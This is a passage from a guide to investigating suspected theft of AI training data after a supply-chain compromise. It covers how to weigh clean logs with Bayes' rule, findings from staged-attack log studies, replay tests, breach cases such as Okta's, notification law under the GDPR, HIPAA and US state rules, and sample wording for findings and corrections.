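If the log covers 70% of the exposure window, a theft is equally likely at any hour, and investigators recognise 90% of the thefts that the log records, they will catch 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of thefts. With a log of the whole window, they would catch 90%. All of these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for thefts of training data.

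| Logs | Thefts caught | Companies with clean logs: robbed / not robbed | Chance of theft after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 300 / 700 | 30% |
| 70% of the window | 63% | 111 / 665 | 14% |
| Whole window | 90% | 30 / 665 | 4% |
| Whole window, but the thief took only 1% of the data | 10% | 270 / 665 | 29% |

Without logs, the probability stays at 30% no matter how carefully anyone searches. SANS, a security training organisation, tells analysts "No logs = no conclusions" in *uncident response*.

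The last row assumes that the logs would catch only one small theft in ten. A clean result then hardly changes the probability. If the logs caught only 5%, the same as their false-alarm rate, a clean result wouldn't change the probability at all. The example company's daily traffic totals are worse still, with a 0.8% chance of flagging a 1% sample.

Responders don't know how much a thief would have taken. Suppose the 30% chance of theft consists of a 20% chance that someone copied everything and a 10% chance that someone took a 1% sample. After a clean result from the whole-window log, the chance of a full copy falls to about 3%, but the chance of a small theft rises slightly, to about 12%, because the probability removed from a full copy is spread across the remaining possibilities. Reporting only the overall figure of 14% would hide that most of the remaining risk is of a small theft.

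A second log helps if it misses different thefts. If two logs each miss 37% of thefts independently, only about 14% of thefts would escape both, and clean results from both would lower the probability of theft from 30% to about 6%. But logs often miss the same thefts. If a thief reads cached shards on a training machine, the bucket's read log and the key-use log both miss the theft for the same reason, so checking the second log adds no evidence about that kind of theft.

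### What seven staged attacks left in the logs

SynthChain, a collection of logs from staged supply-chain attacks, is the best public test of how much different logs record. For *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on their own test machines, most based on real malicious packages. Two used Python packages with names resembling popular ones, and two used JavaScript packages. The others involved a tampered installer for trading software, stolen build-system credentials and a machine-learning model with a back door.

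The researchers collected 11 types of log, including Windows events, Linux system and audit logs, network connections, name lookups and alerts from an intrusion detector. Of about 590,000 records, they marked 2,919 as containing a known trace of the attack, such as the attacker's address. These records were all in 22 of the 40 log files, so an investigator who opened only the other 18 would have found none of them.

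The study then tested how much of each attack a fixed set of simple rules could recover. The rules looked for broad steps such as installing a package, downloading more code, connecting to an outside machine and sending data out. Even with the best single log for each attack, the rules found only 9 of 23 expected steps (39%). With the best pair of logs, they found 64%, the study's headline gain of about 1.6 times.

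That comparison overstates the benefit of a second log, because the 39% covers six attacks and the 64% only three. On the same three attacks, the best single log revealed 5 of 11 steps and the best pairs revealed 7, or 1.4 times as many. Adding every other available log to those pairs revealed no further steps. The useful pairs combined a log of activity on the machine with a log of its network traffic, so a company with three logs of the same kind may learn less than one with two of different kinds.

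The study sorts the failures into three types. In a missing-phase gap, the collected logs contain no steps from an expected phase. In an attribution break, the logs show the steps but no shared process, user or connection that would link them, as when a network log records an upload but not the program that sent it. In the third type, ambiguity, a record fits an attack and ordinary work equally well.

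Ambiguity was the main problem with exfiltration. When the researchers searched for traces they already knew, they found some for all six exfiltration steps they had documented, but the general rules missed exfiltration in five of the seven attacks. They went back to the raw logs for 14 steps that the rules had missed and found usable evidence of ten. They classed the other four, all exfiltration, as ambiguous. In the attack with the tampered installer, for instance, the log showed outside connections but not how many bytes they carried.

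An investigator who knows the thief's server address is therefore in a much better position than one who searches for anything unusual. Responders to a poisoned package often know the address, because security companies publish the ones they find in the payload. A thief who returns later with stolen keys will probably use other addresses.

The logs were worst at recording what the attackers did on a machine before sending anything. They contained traces of only 2 of the 6 steps in which the attackers explored the system and 4 of the 9 in which they gathered data. Most of the missing steps ran entirely in memory. A thief could also read and pack the cached shards on a training machine entirely in memory.

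*FuseChain* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a machine-learning detector to the same collection. On average, only 5.1 of an attack's 6.9 stages left a known trace in the logs the researchers processed. The 500 records the detector ranked most suspicious covered about half of those visible stages, or two-thirds after the researchers stopped near-identical records from crowding out the rest. Alerts from the intrusion detector separated malicious from harmless records very well, but they were usable in only three of the seven attacks, so a lack of alerts would have been misleading in the other four.

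The 39% measures how many steps of an attack a few rules could recognise, so it would be a mistake to use it in Bayes' rule as the chance of catching a theft. A careful investigator would often do better, but a real company could do worse. The test machines' ordinary activity came from a program that picked tasks at random, and none of them was reading hundreds of gigabytes for a training job. The thefts were also small. In one attack, the connection that carried the stolen data sent 128 KB in total, about the size of three of the example company's conversations. Seven attacks are too few for a reliable average, and the paper's figures on false alarms are inconsistent. Its summary reports none when the rules used all the logs, but an appendix describes two kinds of false step in the attack with the tampered model.

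### What a negative finding needs

Responders can support a finding that no data was stolen only if four conditions hold. They must have listed every route by which the data could have left, and they must have unbroken logs of those routes for the whole exposure window. The intruder must have been unable to alter the logs. Responders must also show that the logs would reveal a theft of the size they want to rule out.

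Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, failed to meet the first two in its investigation of a break-in in autumn 2023. An intruder was downloading files that customers had attached to support cases (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). Okta's investigators searched the log for files opened through a case, but the intruder had used a separate "Files" tab, which produces a different log entry. For 14 days the investigators missed the suspicious downloads, although they were in the log. They found them only after a customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an address that the intruder had used.

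On 18 October, a day after shutting the intruder out, Okta noticed that its log was missing the final hours of the intrusion because some entries had arrived late. It searched again and found more stolen files. A finding written on 17 October would have been wrong even if the investigators had looked for every type of log entry.

Regular activity can reveal such gaps. The example company's training job reads a shard about every 68 seconds, so ten minutes without an entry while the job is reading would mean that entries are missing. But the job's last reads come at about hour 63, and the stolen training credentials worked until hour 72. For those last nine hours the company would expect an empty log even if logging were working, so it can't detect a gap this way. It can instead use Amazon's hourly digest, a signed list of log files that arrives even when there is nothing to report. It should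 also check the administrative log for changes to the logging settings.

An intruder may create a gap deliberately. *Fear the Dark* (Barnhart, 2025) calls gaps in the evidence "dark periods" and warns that attackers exploit them. Six of the seven SynthChain attacks involved deleting files to remove traces, and LiteLLM's intruder deleted job records within minutes. A lack of traces in records kept on the infected machine is therefore weak evidence that no data was stolen. A lack of traces in the storage and flow logs is much stronger evidence because the cloud provider writes them, provided that the intruder couldn't use the stolen credentials to delete them or turn them off. At the example company, none of those credentials gave permission to change the logging settings or access to the account that holds the logs.

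An unexplained gap in a log can be evidence of theft. Suppose 20% of thieves delete part of a log, while accidents cause a similar gap at 2% of companies that lost nothing. Among the 1,000 companies, 60 of the 300 victims and 14 of the other 700 would have a gap. A company that finds one should raise its probability of theft from 30% to 81%. If the cloud provider confirms that the gap came from an outage affecting all its customers, the gap is equally likely with or without a theft, and the probability stays at 30%.

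### The replay test

Responders can test whether their logs would reveal a theft by sending harmless data out through the suspected route and checking whether the usual search finds it. *The value of the True Positive* (2022), from Vectra's Unfiltered, recommends this test before anyone concludes that data was not stolen.

The example company makes a 500 MB file of random bytes, the size of one shard. Random bytes don't compress, so the file stays the same size on every route. The company puts copies, under a distinctive name, in the main bucket and on a clean machine with the same network and logging settings as the infected one. A responder then transfers the file out, using a new role with the same permissions as the stolen one, because reactivating the real credentials would let the thief back in. The responder records the time of each transfer and waits a day for delayed log entries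 to arrive. A colleague who doesn't know the times, the file name or the destinations then searches for signs of theft, because someone who knew them would make the logs seem better at revealing theft than they are.

| Route | What the colleague finds |
|---|---|
| Download from the bucket to an outside address | A 500 MB read from an unfamiliar address in the object-read log |
| Direct copy from the bucket to an outside account | A copy entry in the object-read log, but no network traffic |
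| Upload from the machine to an unfamiliar address | About 340 sampled packets in the flow log |
| Upload from the machine to a site it uses every day | Nothing that stands out |
| Upload from the machine to someone else's bucket in the same region | Slightly more storage traffic than usual, too little to stand out |
| Name lookups from the machine, with a 20 KB file | Nothing, because the company keeps no name-lookup log |

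If the colleague misses the file, the team repeats the test with larger files until the colleague finds one. This gives the smallest transfer the team can detect on each route.

The results allow a strong finding about the main bucket. The log covers the whole window and can show an outside read or direct copy of even a single shard, and the company has found neither in the real entries. Amazon doesn't guarantee delivery of every entry, so it would be safer to claim that the log would reveal the theft of a few shards than of just one.

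The company can rule out theft of the full dataset from the cached copy on the training machine, but not theft of a 1% sample. The gateway and private-route totals are too small to include the full dataset, even compressed. Name lookups weren't logged, but a hard limit on their rate can stand in for the missing log. Amazon's name server accepts at most 1,024 lookups a second from each network connection, and sending 80 GB of compressed data this way in 66 hours would have taken about 2,200 a second. Lookups sent to any other name server would appear in the flow log.

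Passing the test once proves only that a theft can be found in the logs. If the colleague finds three staged thefts out of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Finding twenty out of twenty would raise that lower bound to 86%. With a detection rate of 86% instead of 90%, the earlier calculation gives a 6% probability of theft instead of 4%. These figures apply only to thefts like the staged ones, since a real thief may use a method that nobody tested.

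The test also shows how logging works today, which may differ from how it worked during the exposure window. Responders can partly check the earlier logging by looking for ordinary events they know happened then. Vectra's article suggests that anyone searching for one address should first confirm that the log shows other addresses from the same period. At the example company, the training job's reads provide this check until hour 63.

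Okta discovered the full extent of its breach by rerunning the intruder's reports in its support system. In *October Customer Support Security Incident*, Bradbury describes how investigators compared the resulting files with the logged downloads and found that one of the intruder's files was larger than theirs. When they removed the report's filters, the sizes nearly matched, and they realised that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of that support system. Three and a half weeks earlier, Okta had said that 134 customers were affected, less than 1% of its total.

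The size comparison worked because Okta had logged the number of bytes. Many companies have no such record. IBM's *identifying exfiltrated data part 1* reports that the company's investigators can often see everything an intruder did but still can't determine which files were in a large upload. A replay test done before an incident would reveal this weakness in time to fix it.

### Arbitrary starting points and invisible thieves

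Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a poisoned package leads to stolen training data, so some people object that the starting probability is arbitrary and that the result must be too. Someone who starts at 10% and someone who starts at 60% will still disagree after reading the same logs.

| Starting probability | After a clean result, if logs catch 63% of thefts | After a clean result, if logs catch 90% |
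|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 14% | 4% |
| 60% | 37% | 14% |

People who disagree about how probable a theft was to begin with can still agree on how strong the evidence is. Taroni and colleagues measure this with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under each explanation. Suppose the logs come back clean 95% of the time when there was no theft. If they catch 90% of thefts, a clean result is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely without a theft as with one. If they catch 63%, it is only 2.6 times as likely. Because the ratio doesn't depend on the starting probability, responders can report it with the evidence behind it and let each reader apply it to their own starting probability.

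The objection does count against reports that give only a final percentage. "A 4% chance of theft" sounds like a measurement, even if two of its three inputs were guesses. The detection rate deserves at least as much suspicion as the starting probability, because a company that wants good news can easily overestimate how likely its logs are to reveal a theft. The replay test helps because it replaces one of the guesses with an experimental result.

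The other objection, that clean logs prove nothing because a skilled intruder leaves no traces, would hold only if every thief were that skilled. Suppose one thief in five can avoid the logs completely, and the logs reveal 90% of thefts by the rest. The logs then reveal 72% of all thefts, and a clean result lowers the probability of theft from 30% to 11%. That is still a large drop, though much less reassuring than 4%. Most of the remaining 11% comes from the skilled thieves, so a company with reason to expect one, such as an AI lab that a foreign intelligence service might target, should put less trust in clean logs.

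An intruder with full control of a training machine can read files in memory and falsify the machine's own records. But to take 240 GB, even a very skilled intruder has to send it through equipment that the cloud provider runs and measures. They could reduce the volume, spread it over a longer time or disguise it as normal traffic, but each of these limits how much they can take before the exposure window closes, unless they also break into the provider or the account that holds the logs. This reasoning doesn't rule out a small theft, such as the agents' uploads from Hugging Face.

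## Deciding whom to notify and wording the finding

The example company's logs rule out some thefts and leave others possible, and the law determines what the company must do about those it can't rule out. Many notification laws require much less than proof that data left. Some apply as soon as an intruder gets access, and some require notice unless the company shows that harm is unlikely. A company can therefore have a duty to notify while its own verdict is still undetermined.

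### The European test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if no one copies the data out. The company that decides how to use the data, called the controller, must notify the national data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The company must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

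The company must report unless a risk is unlikely, so if it can't tell, it normally has to report. The duty is less clear when data was only exposed. If an outsider could have opened a bucket but probably didn't, the company may have found only a weakness, whereas a poisoned package that has run has already put hostile code on a machine with the data. In *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, advises companies that are unsure what an intruder did to assume the worse scenario when assessing the risk.

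The deadline usually arrives before the full finding is ready. Suppose hour 0 at the example company was 09:00 UTC on Monday 2 March. The company learned of the package shortly before it isolated the machine at 03:00 on Thursday, so its 72 hours run out early on Sunday. The last stolen credentials worked until 09:00 on Thursday, and responders should wait until Friday morning for delayed log entries. The replay test requires waiting another day. The company could finish by Sunday only if nothing went wrong, but it doesn't have to, because the GDPR allows it to send information in phases. The Board's guidelines say that a controller shouldn't wait for a detailed forensic examination before assessing the risk.

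### The Board's ransomware examples

The first invented case in the guidelines describes a breach that does not have to be reported. Ransomware scrambles a small manufacturer's data about a few dozen clients and employees. With help from an outside security firm, the company confirms from its logs of all outgoing traffic that no data left during the attack. The data was already encrypted, and the attacker never had the key. The company restores everything from a backup within hours. The Board concludes that the company only has to record the breach internally.

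In the second case, an agricultural company's outgoing logs also show no exfiltration, but the company had neither encrypted its data nor kept an electronic backup. The Board wants this company to notify the authority, mainly because restoring the data from paper took five working days. It also warns that sophisticated malware can edit logs, so unless the company copies its logs to a central server, it "cannot state that the absence of a log entry proves the absence of exfiltration".

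The example company meets that condition because its storage and flow logs go to an account that none of the stolen credentials could reach. But it can't rely on encryption as the manufacturer did. A cloud storage service decrypts each shard for any role with permission to read it, so a thief with the training role's credentials receives readable text. Most training pipelines work this way, so the manufacturer's case is a poor precedent for them even when their logs are good.

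In the Board's fourth case, a transport company loses the card details and identity card numbers of several thousand people. It has to notify both the authority and the customers, who may need to block their cards.

### A law firm that could not tell

The UK kept the GDPR's breach rules when it left the EU, and in 2025 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the law firm DPP £60,000. DPP discovered an attack in June 2022 but couldn't tell whether data had left because of a problem with its records of outgoing data, according to ITPro's *Hacked law firm 'didn't think it was a data breach'*. The law firm Burness Paull writes that DPP treated the attack mainly as an IT problem and didn't regard losing access to personal data as a reportable breach. DPP learned that the data had been compromised when the National Crime Agency said that information about its clients was on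 the dark web. It reported the breach 43 days after discovering it.

The DPP case shows how missing logs can delay notification. DPP couldn't see a theft, so it wrongly treated the incident as one without a theft. The ICO also criticised DPP's technical safeguards and late report, so the case doesn't show that missing logs alone lead to a fine.

Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, writes in its summary of the ICO's ransomware guidance that if an organisation reports a breach and claims that no data left, the ICO will expect logs that support the claim. Responders should therefore save their searches and the results, since a regulator may ask for both months later.

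### The EU's proposed change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would extend to 96 hours the deadline for notifying the authority and require notification only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The EDPB supported both changes in *Digital Omnibus* in February 2026.

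Neither is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the position proposes 96 hours. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, notes that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, the 72 hours and the lower threshold still apply. The package's AI rules passed separately and earlier, so a headline that the Digital Omnibus has passed may refer only to them.

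The new threshold would matter more than the extra day. A draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require a report only if a breach "is likely to result in a high risk". Under the current rules, a company with no logs has to report because it can't show that a risk is unlikely. Under the draft, it might not report because nobody could show that a high risk is likely, which would leave the people in the data to bear the risk. The draft asks the EDPB to propose a list of circumstances that count as high risk, which could include missing logs.

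### The American rules

The US rule for health data, part of a law known as HIPAA, gives the benefit of the doubt to patients. It applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, such as a firm that trains a chat assistant on a hospital's messages. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses health information without permission, the rule presumes a breach. The organisation can rebut this only by showing a low probability that the information was compromised, and its assessment has to cover at least four factors:

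1. what the information contains, and how easily someone could identify the patients
2. who used it or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk

If logs are missing, the organisation can't settle the third factor, and the others seldom help when credentials are stolen. The recipient is a criminal, whose promise to delete the data gives little assurance. A hospital that emails a file to the wrong clinic is in a much better position, because the clinic can confirm that it deleted the file unread. If the organisation can't rebut the presumption, it has to tell patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach.

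State laws apply to most other companies, and they differ on what counts as a breach. Most require unauthorised acquisition of data. California's law, for example, covers residents whose information an unauthorised person acquired or is reasonably believed to have acquired. New York, Florida and some other states also cover unauthorised access. If an intruder opened a file on a company's own machine and nobody knows whether the intruder took a copy, New York residents may be entitled to a notice that Californians are not. Many companies send the same notice everywhere, partly because the difference would be awkward to explain to customers.

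The state laws also cover only certain details, typically a name combined with something like a social security, driving licence or bank account number. Uber's stolen licence data clearly qualified. A support conversation about a late delivery usually isn't covered, although the GDPR would protect it. Responders therefore have to search the affected records for the listed details to find out which state laws apply.

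The table gives the usual result when the data does contain protected details. It is a starting point for a lawyer, since exceptions vary.

| Verdict | GDPR: telling the authority | US health data | States that cover access | States that require acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed exfiltration | Report | Notify | Notify | Notify |
| Access confirmed, removal unknown | Report unless a risk is unlikely | Notify unless the four factors show a low probability of compromise | Notify | Notify if acquisition is a reasonable belief |
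| Undetermined | Usually report | Usually notify, because a low probability is hard to show | Depends on how strong the signs of access are | Often no clear duty |
| Supported negative finding | Record internally | Keep the written assessment | No notice | No notice |

Two other duties can apply even when no personal data is involved. Customer contracts often set shorter deadlines, such as 24 or 48 hours, and may cover suspected incidents, so responders should read the contracts on the first day. The US securities regulator's 2023 rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Losing a secret dataset could be material for an AI company.

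### Training data and the people in it

Lawyers may misunderstand an engineer who says that the stolen data was tokenised. In the payments industry, tokenisation means replacing a card number with a random stand-in that is useless to a thief. But anyone with the tokeniser can turn tokenised training text back into words, so it doesn't qualify for the exemptions that many US laws give to encrypted data.

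If a company removes names from data but keeps a way to restore them, the data is pseudonymised, and under the GDPR it is still personal data for that company. Removing names from the account fields also leaves in the names, addresses and passwords that people type into their conversations. A company that wants to rely on pseudonymisation in its risk assessment should have someone read a random sample of the text. Even if a sample of 300 conversations contained no identifying details, up to 1% of the example company's conversations, or 60,000, could contain some.

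Sometimes a company can't work out whose data it lost, as happened with most of the chats that Notion had sent to Fireworks. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more data about people just to identify them. If contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the company has to reach them with a public announcement or something equally effective. In its guidelines, the Board expects this notice to be in plain sight on the company's homepage. The Board also warns that publicity shouldn't cause further harm, which could happen if a notice told other criminals where to find the files. The notice should describe the data well enough for readers to recognise themselves, for instance by naming the product and the months in which people used it.

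Data scraped from the web raises a similar problem, because the company has no relationship with the people in it. A stolen copy of a page that is still public adds little risk, but the risk is greater if the author has since deleted the page or the company combined many pages into profiles. Responders could check a sample of the URLs to see how much is still online. US state breach-notification laws often exempt public information, but the exemption commonly covers government records rather than everything on the web.

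When the data belongs to business customers, the company holding it may be a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. A processor has to tell the controller without undue delay, even if the risk seems low, because the GDPR leaves the risk assessment to the controller. A company that trained its own model on customers' data may have become a controller for that use, with duties of its own. The contract often doesn't settle which role the company has, and it's better to warn the customer before the lawyers resolve the question.

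### Wording for the four verdicts

A finding should state which copy of the training data and what period it covers, which records were examined, what gaps those records have, and the smallest theft that would have been visible in them. The sample wording below is for the example company, with the facts changed for the first two verdicts.

Suppose the 480 surplus reads in the bucket's log had come from an unfamiliar address instead of a restarted job. The company could then report confirmed exfiltration:

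> Someone outside the company copied all 480 files in our main storage bucket, which contain 6 million support conversations. The read log shows an address we do not use downloading 240 GB between 11:00 and 11:32 UTC on 4 March. We checked this log for 1 to 6 March and found no gaps. The log would have revealed the theft of three or more files, and it shows no other outside download. We do not know whether the thief has passed the data on.

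For the next verdict, suppose an intruder's build job had read part of the raw export from inside the network:

> On 4 March, an intruder read 40 files from our raw export. These files contain about 500,000 conversations. We do not know whether a copy left our network, because we kept no traffic records for the machine that read them. We will treat these conversations as stolen when we decide whom to notify. The read log covers 1 to 6 March without gaps and shows no other files being read. It would have revealed any read of three or more files.

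The undetermined verdict fits the company's experiment tracker, whose subscription plan doesn't include an audit log:

> We cannot tell whether anyone took the 10,000 conversations in our experiment tracker. A stolen key gave access to them from 09:00 UTC on 2 March until 04:00 UTC on 5 March. The tracker did not log reads, so we could not have detected a theft, however large. Our network records do not help, because a thief could have used the key from outside our network.

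The main bucket, on the facts as they really were, supports a negative finding:

> Nobody took three or more of the 480 files in our main storage bucket between 09:00 UTC on 2 March and 09:00 UTC on 5 March. We examined the read log and the record of permission changes for 1 to 6 March and found no gaps. As a test, we deliberately sent out a single file, and a colleague found it. The provider does not guarantee that every log entry arrives, so we cannot exclude the theft of one or two files, which could contain up to 25,000 conversations. This finding does not cover copies stored elsewhere.

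The finding for the cached copy on the training machine should say that the company can rule out a theft of the whole dataset but not a smaller one, because the log of name lookups is missing. At the name server's maximum rate, a thief could have used lookups to send out about 36 GB in 66 hours, or roughly 2.7 million compressed conversations. A theft of that size is very unlikely, since the payload was built to collect credentials and the lookups would have had to run at full speed for almost three days. The company should still give the figure, and can explain in the next sentence why it considers such a theft unlikely.

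A public notice should leave out the estimated probability of theft, but regulators and large customers may find the estimate useful if the company explains the inputs behind it.

### Rewriting a vague notice

Companies often publish something like this:

> We recently identified a security incident involving a third-party software component and acted promptly to contain it. We currently have no evidence that customer data was misused.

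Almost any incident would fit this text. A reader can't tell when it happened, whether the component had access to customer data, or whether anyone kept a record that would show a theft. "Misused" makes the last sentence weaker still, because a thief could have copied everything without having used it yet. The example company could write this instead:

> From 2 to 5 March, malicious software ran on a machine that we use to train our support assistant. The machine held 6 million support conversations, which may include yours if you contacted our support team before 2 March. We know from our records that nobody copied the whole collection from this machine, but we cannot rule out a smaller theft because we did not record one type of outgoing traffic. We also cannot tell whether anyone took 10,000 conversations that we stored in a separate testing tool, and we are writing to those customers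 directly. If you ever sent us a password or access key, we recommend changing it now. If you sent us a card number, we recommend checking your statements and asking your bank whether you need a new card. We will update this page by 20 March, even if we have learned nothing new.

This version may worry more people, and a company's lawyers may object that it could help claimants. But an investigation or lawsuit could reveal each of the gaps it admits anyway, and a company that has disclosed them is less likely to have to retract an all-clear.

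### Early notice or certainty

Early notice is most justified when people can use it to protect themselves. After October's LiteLLM compromise, thieves were testing stolen keys within hours, so telling a customer three weeks later that a key was in a stolen conversation is probably too late. Business customers also need time to search their own logs, some of which expire within days. Under the Board's guidelines, even meeting the 72-hour deadline may not be good enough in high-risk cases.

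Waiting also has advantages. Early notices often name the wrong people or the wrong data, and each correction reduces trust somewhat. Many warnings are also unnecessary. If one in seven companies with clean but incomplete logs has lost data, six in seven of those that warn their customers will alarm them unnecessarily. People who receive many such warnings may start to ignore them.

The two sides are partly arguing about different notices. A warning about stolen credentials is worth sending even if the theft is fairly unlikely, because changing a password takes only a few minutes and a stolen one can lead to the loss of an account. If the conversations contain only old complaints about deliveries, customers can do very little with an early warning, and waiting a week for an accurate list does them little harm. Similarly, under the GDPR's preamble, people who face an immediate risk of damage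 should be told promptly, but more time may be justified when the company first has to stop a continuing breach.

A company should notify regulators and business customers early in either case, because they can deal with an incomplete account. It can say on the first day which data was exposed and what people should do, but it shouldn't say that no data left its systems until it has the records to support that.

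### Correcting a finding

Even a careful finding may need correcting when a supplier produces new logs or stolen files turn up. A correction should quote the earlier claim, name the new evidence and say who is affected. Suppose the tracker's supplier finds server logs that the example company didn't know about:

> **Correction, 19 March.** On 8 March we said we could not tell whether anyone had taken 10,000 conversations from our testing tool. The tool's supplier has since found server logs showing that someone used the stolen key to download 4,000 of them on 3 March. We now consider those 4,000 stolen. The logs cover the whole period and show no other download with that key. We will write to the customers concerned by 21 March.

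The company should also check whether the same mistake affects its other findings. If one supplier had logs that nobody knew about, others may have them too. The company should keep the old notice online with its date and a link to the correction, so that customers who relied on it can see what changed.
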